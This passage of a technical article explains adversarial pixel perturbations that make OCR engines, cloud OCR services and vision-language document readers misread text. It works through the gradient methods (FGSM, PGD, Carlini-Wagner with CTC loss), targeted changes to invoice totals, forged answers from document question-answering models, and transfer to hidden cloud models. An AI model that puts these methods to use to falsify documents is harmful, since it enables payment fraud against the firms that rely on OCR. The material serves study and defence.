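# Adversarial pixel perturbations against cloud OCR, and defences using robust and combined models

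## How an OCR service reads an image and what an adversarial perturbation is

Optical character recognition (OCR) converts printed or handwritten text in an image into characters that software can store, search and use in calculations. An OCR engine is a complete system that takes an image and returns text. Many organisations rent an engine instead of running their own. They send each scan to a cloud service such as Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Textract or Microsoft's Azure Document Intelligence, and pass the returned text to accounting, search or moderation software.

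An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels, chosen to make a model produce the wrong output while a person still reads the original text. Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, demonstrated such perturbations against Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR engine. They wrote that a changed date, number or address in documents such as invoices and contracts would do serious harm.

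### From image file to text

Suppose a clerk scans an invoice to a JPEG file, and the invoice has the line "Total 1,450.00" near the bottom. The OCR service first decodes the file into a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds one brightness value from 0 to 255 if the scan is greyscale, or three such values if it is in colour.

Some services then resize the image or cut it into tiles. According to Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*, the Vision API shrinks an image for OCR only if it has more than 75 million pixels. An A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million, so it passes this step at full size, though later stages may scale parts of it. Low resolution can also hinder OCR without an attack. Microsoft's *Document Intelligence read model* gives a minimum text height of 12 pixels in a 1,024 by 768 pixel image, which is roughly 8-point type at 150 dots per inch.

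Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish far less about what happens next than the developers of Tesseract, whose trained model anyone can download. In the version of Tesseract that Song and Shmatikov examined, a layout analysis finds the regions of the page that contain text and cuts them into images of one line each. Many engines also straighten a crooked page at this stage. If the layout analysis misses the line with the total, no later stage can recover it. Tesseract then normalises each line image, scaling it and adjusting its pixel values to match the training images.

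The line image now goes to the recogniser, the part of the engine that turns an image of text into characters. Older recognisers cut the line into single characters and classified each one, so a bad cut spoiled the result. Tesseract's newer recogniser is a neural network that handles the line as a sequence. Its first layers pick out local shapes and reduce the image to a third of its width. Four recurrent layers, which carry information from one position to the next, combine those shapes with their surroundings. The output layer then gives a probability for each of 111 characters at every remaining position. A line image 300 pixels wide yields 100 lists of probabilities, many more than the 14 characters in "Total 1,450.00".

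One more step, which engineers also call decoding, turns the lists into a string. The engine picks a likely sequence of symbols, merges identical neighbours and deletes a special "blank" symbol, so that c, a, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". The rule has a consequence for amounts of money. The two zeros at the end of "1,450.00" survive only if a blank stands between them, and without it they merge into one. Tesseract does not simply take the likeliest symbol at each position. It uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising sequences and returns the string whose sequences have the highest combined probability. (The training loss for such recognisers, connectionist temporal classification or CTC, sums over sequences in the same way.)

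The text that OCR reads from an invoice is usually processed further. Microsoft's Invoice model, for example, uses the company's Read model as its OCR engine and looks for named fields. In Microsoft's *Analyze document API response*, a sample field called InvoiceTotal contains both the text "$110.00" and the number 110, which other software can use. If the recogniser misreads a digit, that number can be wrong but still correctly formatted.

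### Models that read a whole page

A vision-language model takes images and text and generates text, and developers now use these models to read whole pages. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one of them, DeepSeek-OCR, which combines layout analysis, text detection and recognition in a single generative model. It compresses a page with thousands of text tokens (a token is a short chunk that the model processes as one unit) into a few hundred image tokens, then generates the page as formatted text from them.

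Images still go through some preparation. One set-up applied JPEG compression to each image and gave the model 640-pixel crops as well as a larger view of the page. But the line "Total 1,450.00" no longer has a separate image with its own list of character probabilities. The model generates each token from the whole page and the text it has already written. This helps it read smudged text, but also lets it continue fluently where the pixels give little support.

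The mistakes therefore differ. On demonstration pages with perturbed pixels, Sun and colleagues saw the model repeat passages, stop early and leak parts of its instructions into the transcription. These are qualitative observations from a pilot, so they show that such failures occur but give little indication of how often. A recogniser that reads line by line has no instructions to leak, and an error in one line image normally stays within that line.

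### What the cloud services return and what they hide

Google Cloud's *Detect and extract text from images* describes two kinds of OCR request. TEXT_DETECTION is for any image, such as a photograph of a street sign, and returns the full string plus the individual words with their bounding boxes. DOCUMENT_TEXT_DETECTION is for dense documents and adds the structure of the page. The response format in Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse* is a hierarchy of pages, blocks, paragraphs, words and symbols. Every level can have a confidence score between 0 and 1, and every level from the block down can also have a bounding box. Google Cloud includes confidence scores by default only for DOCUMENT_TEXT_DETECTION, so a customer who sends invoices through TEXT_DETECTION has to set a flag to get them.

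Amazon Textract returns a list of pages, lines and words. According to AWS's *DetectDocumentText*, each item has its text, a confidence percentage, a box and a more exact polygon, and the response includes the model version as a string. AWS's *Text Detection and Document Analysis Response Objects* advises that a person may need to check items with low confidence. AWS defines the score as covering both the recognised text and the geometry points around it, so a single number reflects both whether the word is "1,450.00" and whether the box is in the right place.

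Azure's Read model returns a polygon and a confidence score for each word, and a polygon but no confidence score for each line. The page documenting this format dates from a 2024 preview. Kurpad (2024) announced the finished version, with an improved OCR model, in *Announcing the General Availability of Document Intelligence v4.0 API*, and Microsoft has since made the product part of Azure Content Understanding. The older Azure Vision service also returns words with coordinates and confidence scores (Microsoft, *Call Azure Vision v3.2 GA Read API*).

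None of these formats has a field for alternative readings. If an engine gives "1,950.00" a only slightly higher probability than "1,450.00", the customer receives "1,950.00" and a single score. The provider keeps the model's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The confidence score may fail to flag a misreading. It describes the reading the engine chose, so a perturbation that makes a wrong reading more probable may well raise the score too. Scores can also shift when the provider changes its model. When Google introduced a new OCR model in October 2021, it warned in its *Vision release notes* that the distribution of confidence scores would change. Anyone with a fixed rule such as "send everything below 0.9 to a person" would have had to reset the threshold.

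Google routinely replaces the model without changing the interface. For the most recent OCR change in those notes, from December 2023, customers could test the new model for 90 days before it became the default and could call the old one for another 90 days afterwards. A test result for a cloud service is therefore specific to a date and a model version. Textract returns a version string with each response, and an auditor should store it.

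### The perturbation and its budget

Write x for the original image, δ for the perturbation and x′ = x + δ for the image that the service receives. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value:

max |δᵢ| ≤ ε, where i runs over every pixel value in the image.

The result must also remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a paper-coloured pixel of value 250 can become anything from 242 to 255, and an ink pixel of value 20 anything from 12 to 28. The difference between ink and paper was 230 and is still at least 214, so the print looks as black as before. But the attacker may change every value at once, and a colour image of 1,024 by 768 pixels has about 2.4 million values. Papers that put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 8/255, or about 0.031.

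A small ε does not guarantee that a person can still read the text. For example, pale grey print with a pixel value of 245 differs by only 10 from white paper with a value of 255. If ε is 8, a perturbation can erase that difference by lightening the print and darkening the paper. For faint stamps, watermarks and carbon copies, somebody has to look at the perturbed image to check that the text is still readable.

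Some studies measure the change differently. Song and Shmatikov penalised the sum of squared pixel changes, which allows large changes to a few pixels, and their perturbations altered a tiny fraction of the image around the chosen words. Results under this measure do not convert into a value of ε.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and gradients. Song and Shmatikov assumed full access to the preprocessing, the recogniser and the decoding step, which is realistic for open-source software. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither parameters nor gradients. Sun and colleagues assumed the strictest version, in which the attacker submits an image and gets back only a string. A cloud service user is also in a black-box position, but usually gets bounding boxes and confidence scores as well. This attacker can either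 query the service repeatedly or prepare the perturbation on a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect and uses in place of the hidden one. If the perturbation also causes errors on the hidden model, researchers say that it transfers.

Attacks also differ in their goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong text, and in a targeted attack, a particular one, such as "Total 1,950.00". Let f be the engine, t the true text, t′ the text the attacker wants, and L a loss that grows as the output departs from a given text. The untargeted attacker looks for an x′ within the budget that makes L(f(x′), t) large, and the targeted attacker looks for one that makes L(f(x′), t′) small. A targeted attack is harder because the output has to match the chosen text. It is also more dangerous for a payment system, because "1,950.00" looks like any other amount, whereas an untargeted attack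 on ordinary prose often produces gibberish that a clerk or a spelling check can catch.

### Substitution, omission, invented text and rejection

An attacked image can come back from the service in four ways, and each leaves different traces in the response.

In a substitution, the engine returns wrong characters in place of the right ones. The response is still complete and well formed, and the box around "1,950.00" sits exactly where the amount is printed.

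If the service omits all the text on a page, the customer can notice because the list of results is empty. Google's sample code in *Detect and extract text from images* prints "No text found." in this case, and other samples on the same documentation page check for errors separately. If the service omits only the line with the total, nothing in the response marks the gap, because the service has no record of text it did not detect.

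Invented text is output that matches nothing on the page. A staged engine can produce some by mistaking specks or table lines for characters. A vision-language model can invent whole plausible sentences, and its repetitions and leaked instructions also count as invented text.

Rejection means the service declines to process the image. Textract returns BadDocumentException for documents it cannot read, and other errors for files that are too large or in the wrong format. A pixel perturbation changes neither the format nor the dimensions, so most attacks are unlikely to trigger these errors. Song and Shmatikov found that small perturbations typically made an OCR model reject the input or return nonsense, and that Tesseract rejected heavily perturbed images as too noisy. A cloud service might report such a rejection to the customer as a successful but empty response. If the log records only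 "failed", someone reading it cannot distinguish that case from a corrupted upload.

### Character error rate

The usual measure of OCR quality is the character error rate (CER). It is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the true text:

CER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) / characters in the true text.

The numerator of the character error rate (CER) is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character edits needed to correct the engine's output. If the engine returns "Total 1,950.00" for "Total 1,450.00", one substitution corrects it. The line has 14 characters, counting the space, so its CER is 1/14, or 7.1%. If this is the only mistake on a page of 2,000 characters, the page's CER is 0.05%, which most people would call excellent, even though the payment is wrong by 500.

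CER gives every character the same weight, whatever depends on it. Each of the first four misreadings below has the same score:

| Text returned for "Total 1,450.00" | Edits to correct it | CER of the line | Effect on the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0tal 1,450.00 | 1 | 7.1% | none, if the software still finds the field |
| Total 1,950.00 | 1 | 7.1% | 500 too much |
| Total 11,450.00 | 1 | 7.1% | 10,000 too much |
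| Total 1,45000 | 1 | 7.1% | 143,550 too much, if the software ignores commas |
| (nothing) | 14 | 100% | no payment until someone notices |

Averaging CER across pages makes this problem worse. A smudged scan that nobody has attacked, with 20 wrong letters in its small print, has a CER of 1%, twenty times that of the attacked page, yet the errors may cause no loss. CER can also exceed 100%. If a model returns a 14-character line three times, it adds 28 extra characters, giving a CER of 200%. One such page can dominate the average for a whole test set.

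Testers need to decide how to score rejected images before testing starts. Scoring them as empty text gives them a CER of 100%, while leaving them out makes the engine look better with every image it rejects. Sun and colleagues faced a similar choice in their attack and gave missing or empty results the worst possible score. For invoices, the more direct measure is the share of documents on which the amount, date and account number are all exactly right, with rejections counted separately.

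## How small pixel changes alter the text when the OCR model is known

An attacker with a copy of the OCR model can calculate which pixels to change and in which direction. Developers train a neural network by measuring its error with a loss, using backpropagation to calculate how the loss depends on each of the network's parameters, and adjusting the parameters to lower the loss. Backpropagation can also calculate how the loss depends on each pixel, and the attacker uses this to adjust the image while leaving the parameters unchanged.

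Changes too faint to notice can alter the text because their effects add up across many pixels. Suppose a line image has 12,000 pixels, and changing any one of them by one brightness level changes the loss by 0.0001. Changing a single pixel by 8 levels then changes the loss by only 0.0008, but changing all 12,000 by 8 levels, each in the direction that raises the loss, raises it by 9.6. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the loss by less than 0.1, because about half the pixels would change in the wrong direction and largely cancel the effect of the others. This example treats the model as linear, which is roughly true of real networks only for small changes, but it shows how an OCR engine can read a speckled scan correctly and misread an attacked one that looks cleaner.

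### Three gradient attacks

Most attacks on OCR adapt methods from image classification. Sun and colleagues give the formulas of the three best known. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component. Every pixel value therefore goes up or down by the whole budget ε, unless it reaches 0 or 255 first. To make this untargeted attack targeted, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen text t′ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM takes little computation because it needs only one gradient, but that gradient is calculated at the original image and may be inaccurate once every pixel has moved by 8.

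Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x′ₖ₊₁ = Π(x′ₖ + α · sign(∇L(f(x′ₖ), t)))

The projection Π moves any pixel value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest allowed value. With ε = 8 and α = 2, if every gradient step lowers a paper-coloured pixel that starts at 250, its value goes to 248, 246, 244 and 242, then stays at 242. If the gradient changes direction along the way, the value rises again.

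The Carlini-Wagner attack, named after its inventors, has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · g(x + δ)

D measures the size of the change, g measures how far the model is from the wrong output, and the constant c balances the two. A common choice for g uses the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If the logit is 8.3 for "4" and 7.1 for the attacker's target, "9", then g is 1.2. Once "9" leads, g is zero, and the remaining steps only shrink the perturbation. The attack usually replaces each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the result is always a valid image.

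### The loss for a string

A classifier gives one label to an image. An OCR engine returns a string whose length can vary, and no one marks in advance which strip of the image belongs to which character. The CTC loss deals with this by summing over alignments. An alignment assigns one character or a blank to every position, or frame, in the recogniser's output, and it is valid for a text t if it decodes to t. The probability of the text, and the loss, are

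p(t | x) = Σₐ Πᵢ p(aᵢ | x), L_CTC = −log p(t | x),

where a runs over the valid alignments and i over the frames.

Take a recogniser with two frames and an alphabet of "a", "e" and the blank. In frame 1 it gives "a" a probability of 0.5, "e" 0.4 and the blank 0.1. In frame 2 it gives "a" 0.2, "e" 0.2 and the blank 0.6. Now suppose a perturbation moves 0.1 from "a" to "e" in frame 1 and leaves frame 2 as it was:

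| Frame 1, frame 2 | Text | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | a | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| a, blank | a | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| blank, a | a | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| e, e | e | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| e, blank | e | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| blank, e | e | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| a, e | ae | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| e, a | ea | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| blank, blank | (nothing) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Before the pixel change, p("a") = 0.42 and p("e") = 0.34, so the engine returns "a". Afterwards, p("a") = 0.34 and p("e") = 0.42, so it returns "e". The CTC loss for "e" falls from 1.08 to 0.87. A pixel change of just over 0.05 would have been enough, because the two texts are equally likely at 0.05.

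The sum also determines which changes help the attacker most. Moving 0.1 from "a" to "e" in frame 2 would raise p("e") only to 0.39, against 0.36 for "a", because most of the probability of either letter comes from alignments that have the letter in frame 1. Backpropagation through the CTC loss accounts for this automatically for all the frames of a line at once, so an attacker who wants "e" never has to decide which frame should contain it.

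### The attack on Tesseract

Song and Shmatikov put the CTC loss into an objective of the Carlini-Wagner kind:

minimise c · L_CTC(f(x′), t′) + ‖x − x′‖²

The first term pulls the output towards the attacker's text t′ and the second keeps the image close to the original. They loaded Tesseract's published parameters into their own copy of the recogniser and ran up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent on each word. They then measured the success rates by giving the finished images to Tesseract itself.

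The targets were 120 pairs of antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, such as hire and fire, glad and sad, and ascend and descend. The words in each pair had similar spellings, at most two edits apart for words of up to five letters, three for six to nine letters and four for longer words. The words were rendered in 16 fonts (four typefaces, each in regular, bold, italic and bold italic). Tesseract read 79.17% of the altered words as their antonyms in regular Courier, the lowest rate, and 96.67% in three of the bold or bold italic fonts, the highest. The rate was at least 90% in 14 of the 16 fonts. Tesseract read at least 96.67% of the unaltered words correctly in every font, so poor legibility does not explain the results.

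The perturbations were small, with an average length (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes) between 2.7 and 3.4, depending on the font. If that is on the recogniser's pixel scale of −1 to 1, a length of 3 is equivalent to turning about two pixels from black to white, though the attack spreads the change over many more. Each word was changed to a similar one, which helped because the attacker had to disguise only a few letters, so the experiment does not show that any word can become any other.

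Whole documents gave the attacker more words to choose from. In a collection of 7,945 of Hillary Clinton's emails, 2,207 contained at least one word from the antonym list. Song and Shmatikov rendered an email as an image and replaced only the lines containing the chosen words with perturbed versions. In one email, Tesseract read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21", 5 minutes as 50 minutes and the signature "Terry" as "Jerry". They had picked a date that matched its weekday, so a calendar check would not have revealed the change. In another, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in a statement that the United States would increase its forces in Afghanistan. These are demonstrations on selected emails, and the paper gives no success rate for documents.

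Software that uses OCR text can fail even if the attack doesn't produce all the intended words. Song and Shmatikov attacked images of film reviews whose OCR text was passed to a sentiment classifier, a program that labels a text as positive or negative. On 250 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, 92% of the attacked images produced the intended text, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 5%. On 250 reviews from IMDB, only 88.7% produced the intended text, but accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

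Accuracy started at 100% because the experiment used only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly and whose labels could already be flipped by editing the text. The results therefore show that the image attack can produce those edits in the OCR output, but they are weaker evidence of how easily a random review's label would flip. The edits could also be conspicuous. Bringing the classifier's score for the correct label below 0.1 required changing about 30% of the words in a Rotten Tomatoes review, and Tesseract's output for one of them included "too mess too the Swashbucklers". For the longer IMDB reviews, changing 1% to 2% of the words was enough to bring the score below 0.01.

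### Why a perturbation works only in its own line

An attacker cannot make a perturbed "9" once and paste it into every invoice. Song and Shmatikov give the example of "include", which a perturbation on the first two letters can turn into "exclude". The same perturbation on the same two letters may fail to turn "internally" into "externally". Tesseract's recurrent layers carry information along the line, so the internal representation of "in" depends on its neighbours. The gradient that produced the perturbation was correct for one set of neighbours only. Even the same word needs a new perturbation in each new document. (Nor did the images work on other OCR engines.)

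When the target is a company that processes invoices, this adds only computing time to the attacker's work on each document, because whoever creates the invoice has the whole page and can run the optimisation on the finished line.

Printing is a greater obstacle. To make a perturbation survive it, Song and Shmatikov included changes of scale in the optimisation and continued until the model gave the wrong word a very high confidence score. They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, and Tesseract read "Superiority" as "inferiority". The perturbation had a length of 14.3, about five times that of its digital counterpart, and the word was visibly noisy. They report this one success but no success rate. Large perturbations can also fail because Tesseract returns nothing for noisy images. In a test on 500 images of words, it rejected a larger share as the perturbations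 grew. There is no fixed limit, though, and it rejected an attacked image of "implicitly" at a length of only 2.34, which is less than the average for any of the 16 fonts. This evidence, from one engine, suggests that an invoice is much easier to attack when it arrives as a digital file than when it comes by post.

### Faster attacks and less similar words

Text in photographs, such as shop signs, was at least as easy to attack. In *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2018) attacked a recogniser that combines convolutional and recurrent layers and is trained with CTC, using cropped word images from three standard collections. Each target was a common word of the same length as the original, but it did not have to look similar. In one example, "IMPORTED" becomes "BUSINESS", which differs in all eight positions. The attack produced the target word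 for 100% of the images in two collections and 99.96% in the third.

Their main aim was speed. An attacker who minimises a text loss and a distance together has to choose their relative weight, and a bad choice is costly. On the ICDAR 2013 collection, a heavy weight on distance gave small perturbations but succeeded on only 53.38% of images. With a hundredth of that weight the attack succeeded on 99.90%, but the perturbations were about eight times as large. The usual remedy is to repeat the attack with different weights. Yuan and colleagues let the optimiser learn the weights along with the image, by minimising

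‖x − x′‖²/λ₁² + L_CTC(x′, t′)/λ₂² + log λ₁² + T log λ₂² + 1/λ₂²

where T is the number of frames. A large λ₁ makes distance count for less, but log λ₁² grows in return, so the optimiser cannot simply reduce the weights to nothing. The formula is an approximation. Its derivation replaces the sum over all alignments with a bound based on two of them.

On ICDAR 2013, the method needed 480 steps on average, compared with 1,532 for even a short search over weights. In the largest collection, it needed 682 steps compared with 4,098. Its perturbation was somewhat larger, at 2.15 compared with 1.64 on ICDAR 2013.

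The same paper includes an experiment on strings of handwritten digits, which are closer to an invoice total. The attack could change "24500" by inserting a digit ("294500"), repeating one ("245500"), replacing one ("29500") or deleting one ("2400"). Yuan and colleagues followed the attack step by step and saw the alignment change only near the edited digit, usually within the first 100 steps. At first the perturbation looked like a faint copy of the target digit. Later steps reduced it to marks that a person could not recognise, while the model's output stayed the same. Someone inspecting a finished attack image may therefore be unable to tell which digit the attacker wanted, even with the perturbation amplified.

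### When the model writes one token at a time

Many newer recognisers, and all the vision-language models that read whole pages, generate their output in order. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, attacked both kinds: three recognisers with CTC and two whose decoder uses attention, a mechanism that weights different parts of the image for each character. For a decoder of the second type there are no alignments to add up. The probability of a text t₁, t₂, …, t_T is a product,

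p(t | x) = Πⱼ p(tⱼ | x, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁),

and its loss is the sum of the negative logarithms. The attacker can use the same gradient methods with this loss. On one attention-based model, Xu and colleagues got "2003" read as "2020" and "veer" as "ieee".

Errors spread differently in CTC and autoregressive OCR models. A CTC output layer calculates the probabilities for each frame from the image alone. An autoregressive model also uses the tokens it has already produced, so one wrong token affects the probabilities of every later token. This helps an untargeted attacker, but a targeted attacker who wants to change one digit and preserve the rest of the line has to keep the error from spreading.

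*Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (Beerens and Higham, 2023) tested attacks on the smallest version of TrOCR, which divides a line image into patches and writes the text in word fragments. On the 1,861 test images of a standard handwriting collection, untargeted attacks with invisible perturbations pushed the average CER above 100%. In one line, a perturbation 0.1% of the size of the image (both measured as the square root of summed squares) turned "Thetans" into "Rhetau" and "are" into "one". At 1%, the output no longer matched the page at all, though its words were still somewhat coherent together. At 10%, when the perturbation was visible, the model output part of the alphabet and then repeated "k /".

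The Carlini-Wagner attack caused more errors than FGSM with small perturbations, since it searches for the smallest change that replaces each token. FGSM caused more errors only with larger perturbations, where CER was already above 100%. FGSM keeps lowering the probability of the correct tokens after they are no longer the most likely, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack stops at that point.

In the targeted test, Beerens and Higham picked a random token in each line and tried to replace it with the model's tenth most likely alternative. An attack counted as successful only if the entire line matched the target exactly. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on 25.7% of images and FGSM on 8.5%. In a separate demonstration, the model read "not" as "now" in a handwritten "A robot may not injure a human being".

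The gap between 25.7% on TrOCR and 79% to 97% on Tesseract doesn't show that generating models are harder to control, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. The Tesseract targets were chosen for their similar spelling, and the attack had up to 1,000 steps per image. The TrOCR attack had at most 50 steps, and its target was whichever token came tenth.

### Forged answers from invoices

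Some systems have no separate OCR stage. The user supplies a document image and a question, such as what the total is, and the model writes the answer. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, Pix2Struct and Donut, on 1,000 invoices with five questions each. The attacker knew the model, its preprocessing and the exact question. Knowing the question is plausible because a company that automates invoice data extraction asks the same questions every time.

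They used PGD, and on Donut the ordinary training loss stopped improving before the model gave the target answer. A generating model that always writes its highest-scoring token gives the target answer as soon as each target token leads at its position. The training loss does not stop there. It also rewards raising a token that already leads from a probability of 0.9 to 0.99, which uses up perturbation without changing the output. Pintore and colleagues replaced it with the average, over the target's tokens, of

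(highest logit at the position) − (logit of the target token).

This term is zero wherever the target token already has the highest score, so the gradient concentrates on the tokens that are still wrong. It applies the idea behind the Carlini-Wagner function g at every position in the answer.

The preprocessing code that resizes and normalises an image often has no usable gradient, so the researchers wrote differentiable versions for Pix2Struct and Donut. They also rounded the pixels to whole values after every step, saved the images as files and tested them on unmodified copies of the models. They tried changing the whole page, and also changing only a square patch in the bottom-right corner, with sides 15% as long as the page's shorter side. On A4, the patch is about 3 centimetres wide and covers less than 2% of the page.

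| Model | Area changed | Budget ε | PGD steps | Target answer to one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct | whole page | 8 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Pix2Struct | corner patch | 96 | 25 | almost 100% |
| Donut | whole page | 32 | 100 | just below 80% |
| Donut | corner patch | 96 | 100 | below 20% |

The patch result for Pix2Struct is more worrying for anyone who expects an attack to alter digits, because the attacker changed the answer without touching the text that contained it. A person who compared the printed total with the extracted one would see the discrepancy, but inspecting the pixels around the total would reveal nothing. At ε = 96 the patch is visible, though it could pass for a stamp or a logo.

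The targets were stock phrases, and for a single question the phrase was "No Answer". Pintore and colleagues expect the method to work for false amounts too, but they did not measure this. Both models were also weak on these invoices before any attack, averaging 51.27% and 41.14% for similarity to the correct answer. This matters most for their untargeted test, Denial of Answer, where any answer that differs from the correct one counts as a success, even if the model would have got it wrong anyway.

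Controlling several answers at once was much harder. An attack counted as successful only if every target answer was exactly right. The success rate on Pix2Struct fell gradually as the number of questions rose, but on Donut it was almost zero with just two questions. Answers to questions outside the attack mostly stayed the same, and an untargeted perturbation made for some questions did not work on others on the same page. An attacker who needs to change the supplier, amount and account number to chosen values therefore has a considerably harder task than one who needs to change only the amount.

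White-box attacks also work on larger models. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed pixels only inside a visible watermark. Of the answers that Qwen2.5-VL, with seven billion parameters, had got right on clean pages, 96.81% became wrong. For the slightly larger InternVL2.5, the figure was 71.93%.

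## Whether a perturbation carries over to a cloud service

An attacker targeting a commercial OCR service has no copy of its model and so cannot calculate the model's gradients. The attacker can instead make the perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the service. Transfer depends on whether the two models respond to pixel changes in similar ways.

The surrogate doesn't have to be very similar to the hidden model for a perturbation to carry over. In the earlier example of a line image with 12,000 pixels, moving every pixel by 8 levels in the right direction raised the loss by 9.6. Suppose the hidden model is equally sensitive to each pixel, but its gradient has the same sign as the surrogate's at only 55% of them. The changes at the other 45% lower the loss, so the total rise is 9.6 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.96. This is a tenth of the effect on the surrogate, but still about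 eleven times the typical effect of random noise. At 50% agreement, the perturbation has no more effect than random noise.

The perturbation also has to survive until the hidden model reads it, and OCR engines alter images a good deal before that point.

### How preprocessing removes a perturbation

Song and Shmatikov report that the images that fooled Tesseract did not fool other OCR engines. They explain why but give no error rates. One of these engines was OCRopus, which is open source and, like Tesseract, uses a recurrent network to recognise text. OCRopus binarises the image, turning every pixel black or white, before passing it to the network.

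Binarisation removes nearly all of a faint perturbation. With a threshold of 128, a paper pixel that the attacker has darkened from 230 to 222 still becomes white, and an ink pixel lightened from 20 to 28 still becomes black. If ε is 8, only pixels with an original value between 120 and 135 can cross the threshold. In clean print, these lie along the blurred edges of the letters. An attacker who knew the threshold could concentrate on these pixels, but the Tesseract attack spread its changes over many others.

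Resizing weakens a perturbation more gradually. Suppose each pixel goes up or down by 8 at random, independently of its neighbours, and the engine replaces every block of 2×2 pixels with its average. The root-mean-square (RMS) size of the noise falls from 8 to 8/√4 = 4, and in six blocks out of 16, on average, the four changes cancel completely. An attacker's perturbation isn't random, so how much of it survives depends on its pattern. Averaging preserves an increase of 8 shared by all four pixels in a block, but removes a chequerboard of equal ups and downs.

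Shrinking a page can greatly weaken an attack, as results for the watermark attack by Han and colleagues show. At the original resolution, the attack turned 97.62% of Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers into wrong ones on a sample of 96 pages. When the researchers shrank the attacked pages so that no side was longer than 1,280 pixels, the figure fell to 16.58%, compared with 9.09% for an ordinary watermark. On InternVL2.5 it fell only from 72.02% to 48.89%, probably because that model already resizes each page to fit into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels plus a thumbnail, so the researchers had optimised the perturbation with a resizing step included.

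JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, and a service may apply it even if the customer uploads a lossless file. In *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of compression on a visible background pattern that hides text from a text detector. Without compression, the detector found 3.9% as much of the text as it did on a plain background. This rose to 8.5% after compression at the highest JPEG quality and 20.9% at quality 50. Deng and colleagues suggest that the pattern kept most of its effect because it consists mainly of coarse variations in brightness.

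Even the conversion from colour to grey can matter. Chen, Sun and Xu, in *FAWA*, hid perturbations in coloured watermarks, on the assumption that the engine calculates

grey = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

They fixed red at 255 and blue at 0 and used green to set the grey value. Changing the grey value by 1 requires changing green by 1/0.587, or about 1.7. If a hidden service took the plain average of the three channels instead, the same change in green would alter the grey value by only 0.57, so the perturbation would lose more than two fifths of its strength.

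An attacker can prepare for some of this uncertainty by optimising one perturbation over many versions of the preprocessing, though it may then work less well on the set-up the attacker knows. Deng and colleagues scaled their training images at random, and the perturbation still cut the detector's recall (the share of text it finds) by about 71% after they shrank the page to 60% of its size. Han and colleagues optimised a version of their watermark at several scales. On pages limited to 1,280 pixels, this raised the success rate from 16.58% to 32.89% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 48.89% to 63.89% on InternVL2.5. At full resolution, however, the success rate on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 97.62% to 85.98%.

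### When resizing helps the attacker

Some scaling methods calculate each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. Suppose a service shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from each 4×4 block. An attacker who sets that pixel in every block controls the whole small image. The other 15 pixels in each block can show something else, so a person looking at the full-size file may see one text while the model receives another.

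This is an image-scaling attack. It exploits the scaling method rather than the recogniser, so it needs no gradients or surrogate. The attacker must know the method and the output size, and must change the chosen pixels by far more than 8 or 16 levels, which exceeds the budgets discussed so far. The attack also depends on careless scaling, because if the service averages all 16 pixels in the block, the altered one contributes only a sixteenth of the result. An auditor can look for the problem by saving the resized image and comparing it with the original, but a cloud customer can do this only for resizing that happens before the upload.

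### Different models, neighbouring letters and updates

Song and Shmatikov's images also failed on the other two engines, GOCR and the legacy version of Tesseract. Both cut a line into single characters and classify each one without a recurrent network. A perturbation made for the newer Tesseract relies on information that its recurrent network carries from one letter to the next. When an engine cuts up the line, the classifier receives only a fragment of the perturbation at a time, without the neighbouring letters for which the attacker calculated it.

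The attack's failure on legacy Tesseract is less surprising than the name suggests, because the legacy and newer versions read text in different ways. A shared type of network doesn't guarantee that an attack will carry over either. OCRopus and the newer Tesseract both use recurrent networks, but preprocessing alone was enough to stop the attack.

The hidden parts of a cloud service can also change. When Google replaces its OCR model, images that fooled the old model may stop working. Images that failed earlier may also succeed on the new model, so a provider's update gives customers no lasting protection.

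### Flattening the features of a surrogate

Despite these obstacles, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, disrupted Google's OCR using two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, as surrogates, although neither can transcribe text. The researchers expected the earlier layers of most vision models to detect similar simple features, whether the model classifies objects or transcribes text. If so, a perturbation that disrupts those features in one model should cause some disruption in another.

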